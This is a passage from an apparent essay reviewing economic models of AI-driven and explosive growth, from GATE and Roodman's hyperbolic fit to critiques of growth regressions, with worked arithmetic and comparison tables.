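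The formula applies Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage saving times the task's share of spending. Korinek and colleagues point out that this holds approximately for any efficient economy with constant returns to scale, so the formula does not include σ. It also leaves out any feedback from output to research. Even if AI could affect every task, firms automated all of them, and their labour cost fell to zero, the gain would be only 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year, using Aghion and Bunel's labour share. Acemoglu's forecast is low because of his inputs, but no inputs to this formula could have produced explosive growth.

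### The same product in three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues also start with a product of this kind, but they define the inputs somewhat differently and assume three sets of values for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
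| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and did a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. The TFP gain is about twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and the three assumptions in the top rows contribute about equally to the difference. The modest scenario's TFP gain is about the same as Acemoglu's, but over six years instead of ten.

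GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms also install more machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The size of this increase depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which the authors did not measure but set at 3 in every scenario. At that value, a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. This elasticity is half the long-run value in earlier work by Ben Moll and two co-authors, but higher than the value implied by five years of saving at historical rates. The authors chose a fairly high value because investors around the world finance computing equipment, and companies can build it in a year or two.

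With an elasticity of 1, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent. With unlimited capital at a constant return, it rises to 43 percent. The effect on average wages changes sign, from 9 percent below the path without AI to 30 percent above it. By the standard that Levine and Renelt applied to growth regressions, the GDP gain is robust to this change and the effect on wages is fragile. The effect on wages in cognitive jobs is also fragile because it depends on how quickly employers adjust pay. Across the different speeds of adjustment, these wages end up between 42 percent below and 3 percent above their path without AI, while the GDP gain stays between 29 and 37 percent.

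By contrast, σ has little effect on these results, although its effect is very large when machines become infinitely productive. Excluding the small contribution from new ideas, the paper's TFP equation gives a gain of 12 percent in the extreme scenario if σ is 0.3, 13 percent if it is 0.5, and 15 percent if it is 0.9. The gains are similar because AI slightly more than doubles productivity on 30 percent of the work, which isn't enough for the remaining tasks to become severe weak links. Better estimates of σ would therefore do little to settle disagreements about 2030, though they could matter a great deal for 2060.

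The inputs for 2030 matter much more. Korinek and colleagues asked American adults what AI would be able to do by then, how widely people would use it, and how much time it would save. They ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered all the necessary questions, using that person's answers. The middle half of the resulting GDP gains ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

### When research improves the AI itself

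New ideas contribute so little in these scenarios because the model gives research a share of GDP that does not depend on AI. AI therefore raises the research budget only by as much as it raises GDP, 32 percent in the extreme scenario. With the model's r of 0.35, a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. But this would take decades, and most of the budget increase comes shortly before 2030. By 2030, the stock of ideas is growing by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67.

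This model cannot produce a singularity because research in it never improves AI. According to the paper, the assumed productivity gains in effect already include any self-improvement by AI, and the estimate of the innovation effect is likely a lower bound.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Anton Korinek also co-wrote, includes the missing feedback. It models an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The sectors form a technological feedback loop, since better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve software and help design the next chips. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based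 on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

A simplified example with two fields shows how 5 percent can make a difference. Suppose AI does all the research on software, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of software times the efficiency of chips. Let g_S and g_C be the growth rates of the two efficiencies. If r is 0.8 for software, steady progress requires

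g_S = 0.8 × (g_S + g_C)

For chips, suppose r is 5, in line with the historical estimates, but AI does only 5 percent of the research and the number of human researchers is constant. Then steady progress requires

g_C = 5 × 0.05 × (g_S + g_C) = 0.25 × (g_S + g_C)

The two coefficients add up to 1.05, which is above the 1 needed for steady growth, so progress accelerates. With software alone, the total would be 0.8 and progress would slow down. It would also slow down if r for chips were 3 instead of 5, because the total would then be 0.95. When the total is this close to 1, small errors in the estimates for either field can reverse the conclusion.

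The example also assumes that AI's work has a constant 5 percent weight in chip research. If research tasks are weak links, this weight shrinks as AI makes its part of the work cheaper, and the loop weakens unless AI keeps taking over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, so the dispute is then about how fast it will advance.

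With one group of co-authors, Korinek worked out the effects of a given path of AI progress, and with the other he modelled what might determine that path. The contrast between the two papers therefore does not mean that he has changed his mind. The second model's six-year figure depends on the same measurements of AI progress that make r hard to estimate.

### How quickly machines reach the last tasks

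Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model that includes both weak links and feedback from research. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers from their historical accounting. If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060.

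The computer industry automated 4.2 percent of its remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7 percent in private business, and its machines improved much faster relative to people. But growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year would never eliminate them all. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people did 19 percent of the tasks in private business in 2023. Automating 4.2 percent of the remainder each year would leave people doing about 4 percent of all tasks in 2060. The date of the explosion therefore depends on how much the rate of automation rises, which the historical averages do not show.

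The historical accounting also cannot determine which set of numbers to use, because the choice depends on whether AI will automate nursing and construction as fast as companies have automated the making of computers. The computer numbers are highly sensitive to the language model's task labels. Charles Jones's own work shows how much the framing of a scenario matters. In the modest scenario he helped to write for the Anthropic Institute, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. In his projection with Tonetti based on historical patterns, growth does not reach 2.5 percent until 2075.

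Epoch AI's GATE model produces much faster growth because the speed of automation depends on how much the economy invests in AI. *GATE* (2025) describes three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with software efficiency. The second converts that computing power into automation, which covers both the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third is a standard growth model with constant returns to scale, in which part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner who knows the future chooses all investment to maximise the value of consumption over time.

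The model produced explosive growth sooner than Potlogea and Ho expected. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. Tasks are complements in this model too, with a substitution parameter of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61. They report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually do not prevent large accelerations.

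The task equation helps explain how growth can be so fast while humans still do most tasks. If machines supplied unlimited quantities of 30 percent of labour tasks and the displaced workers moved to the rest, effective labour would rise by a factor of about 2.5 at that σ. Effective labour would grow by 20 percent a year if this automation took five years, but by less than 4 percent a year if it took 25. The high growth rates in GATE come from automating many tasks within a few years, which results from the planner's enormous investment.

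The model's default forecast for 2027 is growth of 23 percent, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They tried to tame the model with three optional additions:

- AI developers receive only part of the benefits of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors are unsure whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whom AI displaces do not move to other tasks.

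With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation.

This is a useful sensitivity test, but all these versions share the same basic structure. *GATE* omits productivity growth from sources other than AI, which probably makes its growth rates too low. It also uses a simple, fixed list of tasks and does not distinguish physical from cognitive ones, so it can't represent a long delay in robotics. Potlogea and Ho are somewhat reassured that critics attack the model from both sides, but this is weak evidence because nobody has shown that the omitted forces are of similar size. They also worry that adding bottleneck after bottleneck would force the model to give a desired answer, but the same objection applies to leaving out delays that most people expect.

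The model's investment figures are another reason for doubt. According to the simulations, the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output. That is fifty times the planned $500 billion Stargate project, one of the largest AI investments announced at the time. Accounting for both limited returns to developers and investor uncertainty lowers the share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho conclude that actual investment may be too low, though they accept that investors may be considering something the model omits. Either way, the forecast of 23 percent growth assumes spending that did not happen, so it tells us little about an economy that invests far less.

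Their conclusion is more moderate than the simulations. They think it is wrong to be nearly certain either that growth above 30 percent a year will happen this century or that it is impossible. They are especially puzzled by economists who confidently dismiss the possibility.

### Whether the explosion depends on a knife-edge

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in their review that the prediction of explosive growth may not depend on the details of any one model. They find that many kinds of standard growth models predict it once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. These include models with increasing returns to scale, models with constant returns, and models with delays in investment.

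Their argument from increasing returns relies on r + β > 1, the condition for a singularity when machines also make the goods. Here β is the exponent on capital, which includes AI workers. If r is 0.32, the estimate for the whole US economy, β must exceed 0.68.

They also consider an economy with constant returns and no new ideas, in which people can invest in AI workers as they do in machines. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the equipment for one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough. If the cost were twice as high, the required rate would be about 32 percent. If it were ten times as high,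 the economy would have to save everything it produced. A long delay in building AI workers lowers growth only slightly.

Finally, they argue that rapid automation could raise output enough within a few years to make growth briefly explosive, even if growth later slowed, as in the GATE arithmetic above.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the technology-policy think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises this review and Davidson's 2021 report. It argues that their results follow trivially from a model known for its knife-edge. In the simplest version, which has no new ideas, growth continues forever if β is exactly 1. Growth eventually fades if β is slightly smaller, and output becomes infinite if β is slightly larger. A forecast that depends on a parameter having an exact value would be extremely fragile.

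The objection is correct about the very long run, but it matters less over a few decades. In the economy of self-copying machines, with the values that gave 30 percent growth but β at 0.95 instead of 1, the growth rate of capital takes roughly 29 years to fall to about 19 percent, by which time there are a thousand times as many machines. If β is 0.8, the rate falls to 17 percent in about ten years and to 3 percent once the number of machines has grown a thousandfold. The result changes gradually with β, and a value just under 1 still allows a generation of extremely fast growth.

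Erdil and Besiroglu had already answered the objection in another way. When the model includes new ideas, growth explodes for any β above 0.68, rather than only at a single value. Here, 1 − β is the weight in production of fixed inputs, such as land, which the economy cannot multiply. An explosion requires this weight to be less than r, so fixed inputs would have to account for about a third of production to prevent one.

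The Foundation for American Innovation replies that an r of 0.32 will not last. It expects the returns to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Part of its evidence is the fall in research productivity that Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found, but this does not support the forecast, because that fall is already the reason r is 0.32 and not higher. Its warning about extrapolation is stronger. The estimate comes from decades in which US research input grew by about 5 percent a year, and it may not apply when AI multiplies that input a thousandfold. If r fell to 0.1, fixed inputs with a weight of 15 percent would be enough to stop the acceleration.

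The weight of fixed inputs may also change. The equation A K^β keeps it constant, but if land and energy are weak links, they will absorb a growing share of spending as everything else becomes abundant. An economy could then satisfy the condition for an explosion when machines take over but stop satisfying it later, and the dispute would be about how much growth happens before that point. Erdil and Besiroglu complain, with some justification, that people who appeal to such limits rarely say how high the limits are.

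The foundation adds that increasing returns in one industry need not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets better with scale eventually runs out of people who want more pizza, and ideas about pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. This resembles the Schumpeterian account of research, in which a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. This objection would weaken the argument from r, but not the one based on cheap AI workers, which does not depend on new ideas. The foundation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and doubts that growth of 30 percent could be sustained.

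Standard models all assume that AI can replace people and that the economy can keep making more of it. Their agreement is good evidence that explosive growth follows from these assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely, just as averaging a million growth regressions doesn't remove a bias they share. Erdil and Besiroglu are fairly cautious on this point. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that figure.

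### What double-digit growth would need within 15 years

Moll and Imas say nothing about 2080 or 2100. They argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent would be a more reasonable baseline. Someone could accept this and also accept Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds by 2100. In their view, growth in double digits requires all of the following:

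- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on what machines produce. This fails if they increasingly want goods that need human contact, messy jobs that machines can't finish, or scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

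The condition about spending mostly concerns weak links. The condition about buyers, which also appears in the foundation's critique, holds by assumption in GATE because the planner invests optimally and no firm has to find customers. None of the simulations described here includes cyber incidents.

Not all five conditions are necessary for a year of double-digit growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which Moll and Imas mention, the economy grows by 15 percent in the year to 2030 although new ideas contribute almost nothing. Automation does not reach the whole economy either, because the model leaves out robotics and AI affects only cognitive jobs, which account for 62 percent of the work. However, this growth is a surge towards a higher level of output. Once AI had taken over the cognitive work it could do, growth would slow unless robots or faster research sustained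 it. The five conditions are therefore a stronger argument against sustained double-digit growth than against a few years of it.

Their list still identifies assumptions that are often implicit in the more optimistic models. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, begin with AI that can already replace people, so a long delay before firms use it would contradict a forecast of explosive growth for 2035 but not their result.

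### The assumption behind each result

For each conclusion, the last column of this table gives a change that would overturn or greatly weaken it. Some of these changes come from the calculations above, not from tests in the papers.

| Work | Main assumption | Source of the assumption | Change that would reverse the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.7% TFP gain in ten years | AI can affect 20% of GDP, and firms automate 23% of that | His reading of early evidence on AI | Aghion and Bunel's inputs, which make the gain ten times as large |
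| Korinek and colleagues: GDP gain of 1.6 to 32% by 2030, no singularity | Reach, use and productivity of AI follow set paths | Data for 2026, assumed values for 2030 | Research that improves AI, which would make a singularity possible |
| Davidson and colleagues: singularity within six years | AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere | A scenario based on trends in AI progress | Weaker feedback between fields, or automation too slow to overcome bottlenecks |
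| Jones and Tonetti: 2.5% growth by 2075 | AI continues the pattern of private business | Historical accounting with a language model's task labels | The computer industry's pattern, which leads to infinite income around 2060 |
| *GATE*: growth above 20% at 30% automation | A planner invests about a quarter of world output in AI | Optimal investment under calibrated parameters | Lower investment, with automation spread over decades |
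| Erdil and Besiroglu: explosive growth is plausible this century | AI replaces most labour, and the economy can multiply most inputs | Standard growth theory and an r of 0.32 | Essential tasks that AI cannot do, or fixed inputs that become severe weak links |
| Moll and Imas: double-digit growth is extremely unlikely within 15 years | Five conditions must all hold, and at least one will fail | Economic reasoning and judgement | All five holding, or fast growth without some of them |

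## Predictions compared with later data

Data that a modeller did not use can sometimes show which of two conflicting assumptions is wrong. AI growth models are too new to have much of a record, but economists have had more than thirty years to check the growth regressions. They have also checked some of the older theories and historical trends that AI models rely on.

### One decade of growth as a guide to the next

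Most of the features in growth regressions, such as schooling and political stability, change slowly. If they determine growth, a country that does well in one decade should usually do well in the next. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck*, tested this using growth in output per worker in 100 countries. The correlation was 0.21 between growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.31 between growth in the 1970s and 1980s. Growth in one decade therefore explained less than 10 percent of the variation in growth in the next. Most of the countries' features, by contrast, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from one decade to the next.

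Without Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, this already weak correlation falls by half. Growth was no more persistent over longer periods. In a smaller group of countries, the correlation between successive 30-year periods from 1870 to 1988 was only about 0.1. Errors in the data could in principle explain the weak persistence, because an overestimate of GDP in 1970 would raise measured growth in the 1960s and lower it in the 1970s. But persistence did not rise when Easterly and his co-authors left a gap of a year or more between the periods.

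They also worked out how well a growth regression could possibly fit. Suppose each country has a fixed underlying growth rate, and each decade adds independent luck. If the correlation between decades is ρ, a regression over n decades with perfect measures of every policy should explain a share

R² = nρ / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

of the variation in growth. With ρ at one third and three decades, this is 60 percent. The basic regressions of Levine and Renelt already explained between 46 and 62 percent, although their measures of policy were far from perfect. With ρ at 0.21, the ceiling would be 44 percent, lower than any of their figures. If the assumption of fixed growth rates is roughly right, economists were probably attributing some luck to policy.

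Some of the luck was measurable. In the 1980s, an improvement in the terms of trade worth 1 percent of GDP a year was associated with growth 0.85 percentage points faster. Economists had often treated a high black-market price for foreign currency as a sign of bad policy, but its coefficient in the 1980s data fell by half once the regression included shocks such as wars and changes in export prices.

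The low persistence may also mean that policies determine how rich a country is relative to others, while technology from the leading countries determines how fast all countries grow in the long run. A good reform would then raise a country's growth only until it reached its new relative income. Easterly and colleagues found some support for this within countries, where regions have similar policies. Among US states, for example, growth in the 1970s had a correlation of −0.68 with growth in the 1980s. Under either interpretation, a coefficient that fits growth in one period is a poor basis for forecasting a country's growth in the next.

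### The old coefficients in newer data

Michael Kremer, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the subject almost thirty years later. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You 2021) took most of its variables from a 2005 survey of growth regressions. It estimated each variable's coefficient twice, once for growth from 1985 to 1995 and once for growth from 2005 to 2015, holding initial income constant. It then fitted a line through the later coefficients plotted against the earlier ones. A slope of 1 would mean that the coefficients had kept their size on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that the earlier coefficients did not help predict the later ones.

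| Variables | Slope |
|---|---|
| Solow variables (investment, population growth, education) | 0.86 |
| Culture | 0.74 |
| Slow-changing factors, such as geography and the historical roots of institutions | 0.41 |
| Policies and institutions that can change quickly | 0.18 |

The paper's conclusion gives 0.74 instead of 0.86 for the Solow variables, but the last group clearly ranks lowest, with old coefficients that explain only 6 percent of the variation in the new ones. In 1985, a country one standard deviation higher on an index of political rights could expect to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the following decade. By 2005, this advantage had practically disappeared. The corresponding figure for education fell only from 0.96 to 0.70. Mendez (2026), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the analysis and found a slope of 0.19 for the policies, almost the same as the original.

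One explanation is overfitting. Publishing mainly significant results favours variables whose coefficients happen to be too large in the first sample, so later estimates should be smaller. The Solow variables were less exposed to this problem because they were chosen beforehand on theoretical grounds.

But the world also changed. Average tariffs fell from 9.5 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2010. Before 1995, about a tenth of countries had inflation above 100 percent, and after 2000 hardly any had inflation above 50 percent. If extreme inflation severely damages an economy while moderate inflation does little harm, the coefficient on inflation would shrink once the extreme cases were gone, even if the original estimate was right for its time. This explanation works only if the relationship between inflation and growth is curved. If every extra point of inflation did equal damage, a narrower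 range would make the coefficient harder to estimate but would not make it smaller. Kremer and colleagues found little evidence of curved relationships, though they had too few data to rule them out.

They prefer a third explanation, which they call speculative. Countries with good measured policies in 1985 may also have had many unmeasured advantages, and this link may have weakened as poor countries adopted the same policies. If so, the old coefficients correctly described the countries of the time but never captured the effect of the policies themselves.

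Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, dispute that the effects weakened. They give each country its own constant, so the regression mostly compares each country with itself at other times. With this method, they estimate that a lasting change to democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent after 25 years, and that the effect has, if anything, grown. They also re-estimated the original equation for every starting year. The coefficient on democracy rises and falls repeatedly, so part of the apparent decline comes from choosing to compare 1985 with 2005.

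Kremer and his co-authors answer that country constants remove the differences they want to study. I think their test is the relevant one for judging the 1990s regressions, since most of those compared countries with each other and had no country constants.

 For a government deciding whether to hold free elections, Acemoglu and Molina's comparison is closer to what it needs to know.

New data can also support a discredited idea. Easterly reported in 2019 that growth in Africa and Latin America had been good after economic reforms, unlike in the disappointing 1980s and 1990s, though he did not claim that the reforms caused it.

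### Jones's test of early growth theory

Charles Jones got a much clearer result by testing a theory. Around 1990, Paul Romer and other economists had built models in which research causes growth. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, reduced them to one equation:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. This is the idea production function with λ and φ both equal to 1, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate of technology.

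The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from less than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If productivity was growing by 1.5 percent a year in 1950, the theory implies that it should have been growing by more than 7 percent a year by the late 1980s, but its growth showed no upward trend. France, Germany and Japan also had many more researchers, and their productivity growth was flat or falling. The theory also fails if the four countries are treated as a single research community, because the number of researchers rose in all of them. For the theory to hold, some other force would have had to shrink exponentially to cancel the increase, and Jones could not think of a plausible one.

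A second set of models, in which growth comes from investment in machines and skills, also did badly. They imply that a permanent rise in the investment rate raises growth forever. Jones estimated that the effect lasts eight to ten years at most.

He also showed that a forecaster could have done well without a theory. A straight trend through the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929, extended to 1987, misses the actual figure by only about 5 percent. But the United States is a favourable case. Japan's growth was about four percentage points a year higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929. Even the US estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the change in growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, which is still narrow enough to reject a theory that predicts a fivefold increase in growth.

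Jones proposed to keep the research equation but let φ be less than 1. Growth is then δL/A^(1−φ), which stays constant only if L and A^(1−φ) grow at the same rate. This gives

g_A = g_L / (1−φ)

and is the origin of the semi-endogenous models that most AI growth models now use. US research employment grew by a little over 4 percent a year in these data, so productivity growth of 1.4 percent requires 1−φ to be about 3, close to the value Bloom and his co-authors later found.

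The new model fits the flat growth rate perfectly, but a companion paper, Jones (1995), presents it as a version of Romer's model modified to be consistent with this evidence. For any two positive growth rates of research and technology, some value of φ below 1 makes the equation hold exactly. If research had grown by 1 percent a year and technology by 4, φ would have been 0.75. An AI modeller who sets φ from twentieth-century data and then cites the match with twentieth-century growth as support is using the same fact twice.

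Testing a model requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose growth in research slows permanently from about 4 percent a year to 1 percent, as it might when populations stop growing. If 1−φ is 3, productivity growth should eventually fall from 1.4 percent a year to a third of a percent. But it would take almost 40 years to fall by half, so even this test would take decades.

### World population and output over the very long run

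Over thousands of years, growth has not been flat at all. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer explained why with two assumptions. More people have more ideas, and for most of history better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size:

(dP/dt) / P = bP

"Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990", by Michael Kremer, tested the theory that larger populations produce more new technology, which in turn lets population grow faster. Kremer found that world population since one million BC fitted this pattern well until recent decades. He also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By about 1500, the larger regions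 generally had more advanced technology, as the theory predicts, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence does not depend on estimates of ancient world population, but it consists of only five cases, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The equation fails badly after the 1960s. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, when there were about 3.5 billion people, which implies a b of 0.6 percentage points per billion. At today's population of more than 8 billion, the equation predicts growth of almost 5 percent a year, but actual growth is below 1 percent. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a similar curve and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer's own model avoids this error because population growth in it falls once people become rich.

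Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 instead of population. The figures he gives for his best-fitting curve imply

Y = 30.7 × (2047 − t)^(−1.79)

where t is the year and Y is output in quadrillions of 1990 dollars. Output becomes infinite in 2047. The growth rate is 1.79/(2047 − t), and each doubling of output raises it by about 47 percent.

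The curve matches the level of output over twelve millennia, and for 2019 it gives $79 trillion, close to the actual $74 trillion. But it implies growth of 6.4 percent that year, almost twice the actual average of 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. It also implies that output would rise by 67 percent from 2019 to 2026, whereas growth of 3 percent a year, roughly the recent pace, would give 23 percent.

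Roodman also fitted a model with random shocks. Output explodes before 3000 BCE in some simulated histories and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. This range assumes that the equation has the right form. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 percent probability that growth will reach 30 percent a year by 2043.

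Roodman then ran a hindcast. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated values. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row would occur by chance in only about 1% of series of 14. The four results since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimated growth during industrialisation and has overestimated it for the past three decades.

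Other studies don't show the recent errors because they cover only earlier years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits its curves to the years from 1 to 1973. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports faster-than-exponential population growth up to 1970, about when the growth rate peaked. A good fit over those years is not evidence that the pattern continued afterward.

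The slowdown does not refute the theory behind the curve, because the link from higher output to more people broke when birth rates fell. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that theories with diminishing returns to research are therefore consistent with flat growth since 1880. This is a better defence than choosing φ to fit, because anyone can check the fall in birth rates separately. But it removes the support for the 2047 date, because extending the curve that far assumes that the old feedback from output to ideas still works. If AI has to restore that feedback, the date depends on when AI can do so, which cannot be estimated from ancient population figures.

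### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined newer archaeological data and found little sign that growth had risen steadily before modern times. In his view, the evidence fits a single jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration.

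Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the historians who compiled the most widely used population estimates, write in a passage Roodman quotes that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Figures for ancient output add little independent information. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the estimated income needed for bare survival. If historians fill the gaps between their estimates with smooth curves, a smooth curve will fit the result better than it should.

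Defenders of a long acceleration reply that growth in the distant past must have been very slow on average, whatever the errors in the data. Some arithmetic supports them. Roodman puts world output at about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of about $103 billion for the year 1, which implies average growth of 0.04 percent a year. Growth then averaged 0.11 percent a year until 1820, when output reached $741 billion. If the population in 10,000 BCE was only a tenth of the estimate, average growth before the year 1 rises only to 0.065 percent a year.

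Growth probably sped up before modern industry, but two averages are not enough to tell whether it rose smoothly with the size of the economy or jumped a few times, for instance when people took up farming. Forecasters can use a smooth relationship to date the next acceleration, but not a few jumps with separate causes. Roodman's hindcast supports Garfinkel on this point, because the nineteenth century looks like a break with the earlier pattern.

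Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, first drafted in 2020, still gives an explosion date of 2047. He does not take infinite output literally. In one of his simulations, a growing economy uses up natural resources, and output accelerates much as it did in history and then collapses. Two models can therefore reproduce the general shape of past growth but predict completely different futures.

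### Nordhaus's search for early signs

William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth had begun to accelerate, instead of extending a curve, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal article 2021). In his model, growth can explode if the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above 1, because an input that the economy can multiply without limit then gradually comes to dominate production.

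Nordhaus tested for several trends that should be visible before growth explodes. Buyers should shift their spending towards the products whose prices fall fastest. Productivity growth should rise, and so should the amount of capital per unit of output. Capital should receive a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Most of these tests failed on US data. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital did rise, but so slowly that he put any singularity on the order of a century away.

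Jones and Tonetti's data on income shares give a partial update. Capital's share of income has risen in US private business, but computers' share has fallen since the late 1990s boom. Computers' share of income differs from information technology's share of capital, but Nordhaus's model implies that it should have risen too.

Neither kind of result is decisive. Capital's share can rise because firms gain market power, or because machines take over more tasks while σ remains below 1. If the share rose by half a percentage point a year from its 2023 level of 42 percent, it would reach 80 percent after 76 years, but this assumes that automation continues at a steady pace. The tests are good evidence that no gradual takeover by computers was far advanced when Nordhaus ran them, but they are weaker evidence about whether a sudden takeover could happen.

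### No past case of near-complete automation

Machines have taken over almost all of the work in some occupations, such as connecting telephone calls, but never in a whole economy. When telephone exchanges became automatic, the operators could look for work elsewhere, and people still did most of the tasks the exchanges depended on. Such cases can help estimate how fast firms adopt a technology and how easily workers change jobs, but not how output behaves when machines also build the machines, run the power stations and do the research.

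The same gap limits what we can learn about AI from Jones's test. His data count against models in which more investment raises growth permanently, including the model of self-copying machines. But he tested them on economies where machines needed human workers, a condition that full automation would remove. His results therefore show that the model was wrong about the twentieth century, but not whether it would be right about an economy without human labour.

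History is also a poor guide to the speed of the feedback. In Kremer's theory, new ideas allow the population to grow, and world population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year. A factory could produce AI workers far faster, and delays that did not matter at the old pace, such as building a power line or testing a drug, might then limit growth. Roodman notes that his equations leave out such delays because they assume every innovation spreads instantly.

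A good fit to past data can therefore support a model's account of research, saving or substitution over the range that economies have already covered. Full automation lies outside that range, and the closest precedent suggests that models may predict such a change poorly. Roodman's model, when fitted to all the data up to 1700, implied only about a 5 percent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was.

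## What current data, expert surveys and bets can show

American workers have been producing more per hour since about 2022, while companies have spent enormous sums on AI. Federal Reserve staff reviewed the evidence for a connection in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They describe a boom in data centre construction and rapid growth in the use of AI, though most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Demand for memory chips and other equipment has raised prices enough to add to inflation. The effects on jobs and national productivity look small and mixed. The recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI, but the staff still think large and lasting effects from AI are likely.

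### Productivity since the pandemic

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates that output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but single quarters fluctuate a lot. Over the four quarters ending then, it also rose by 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

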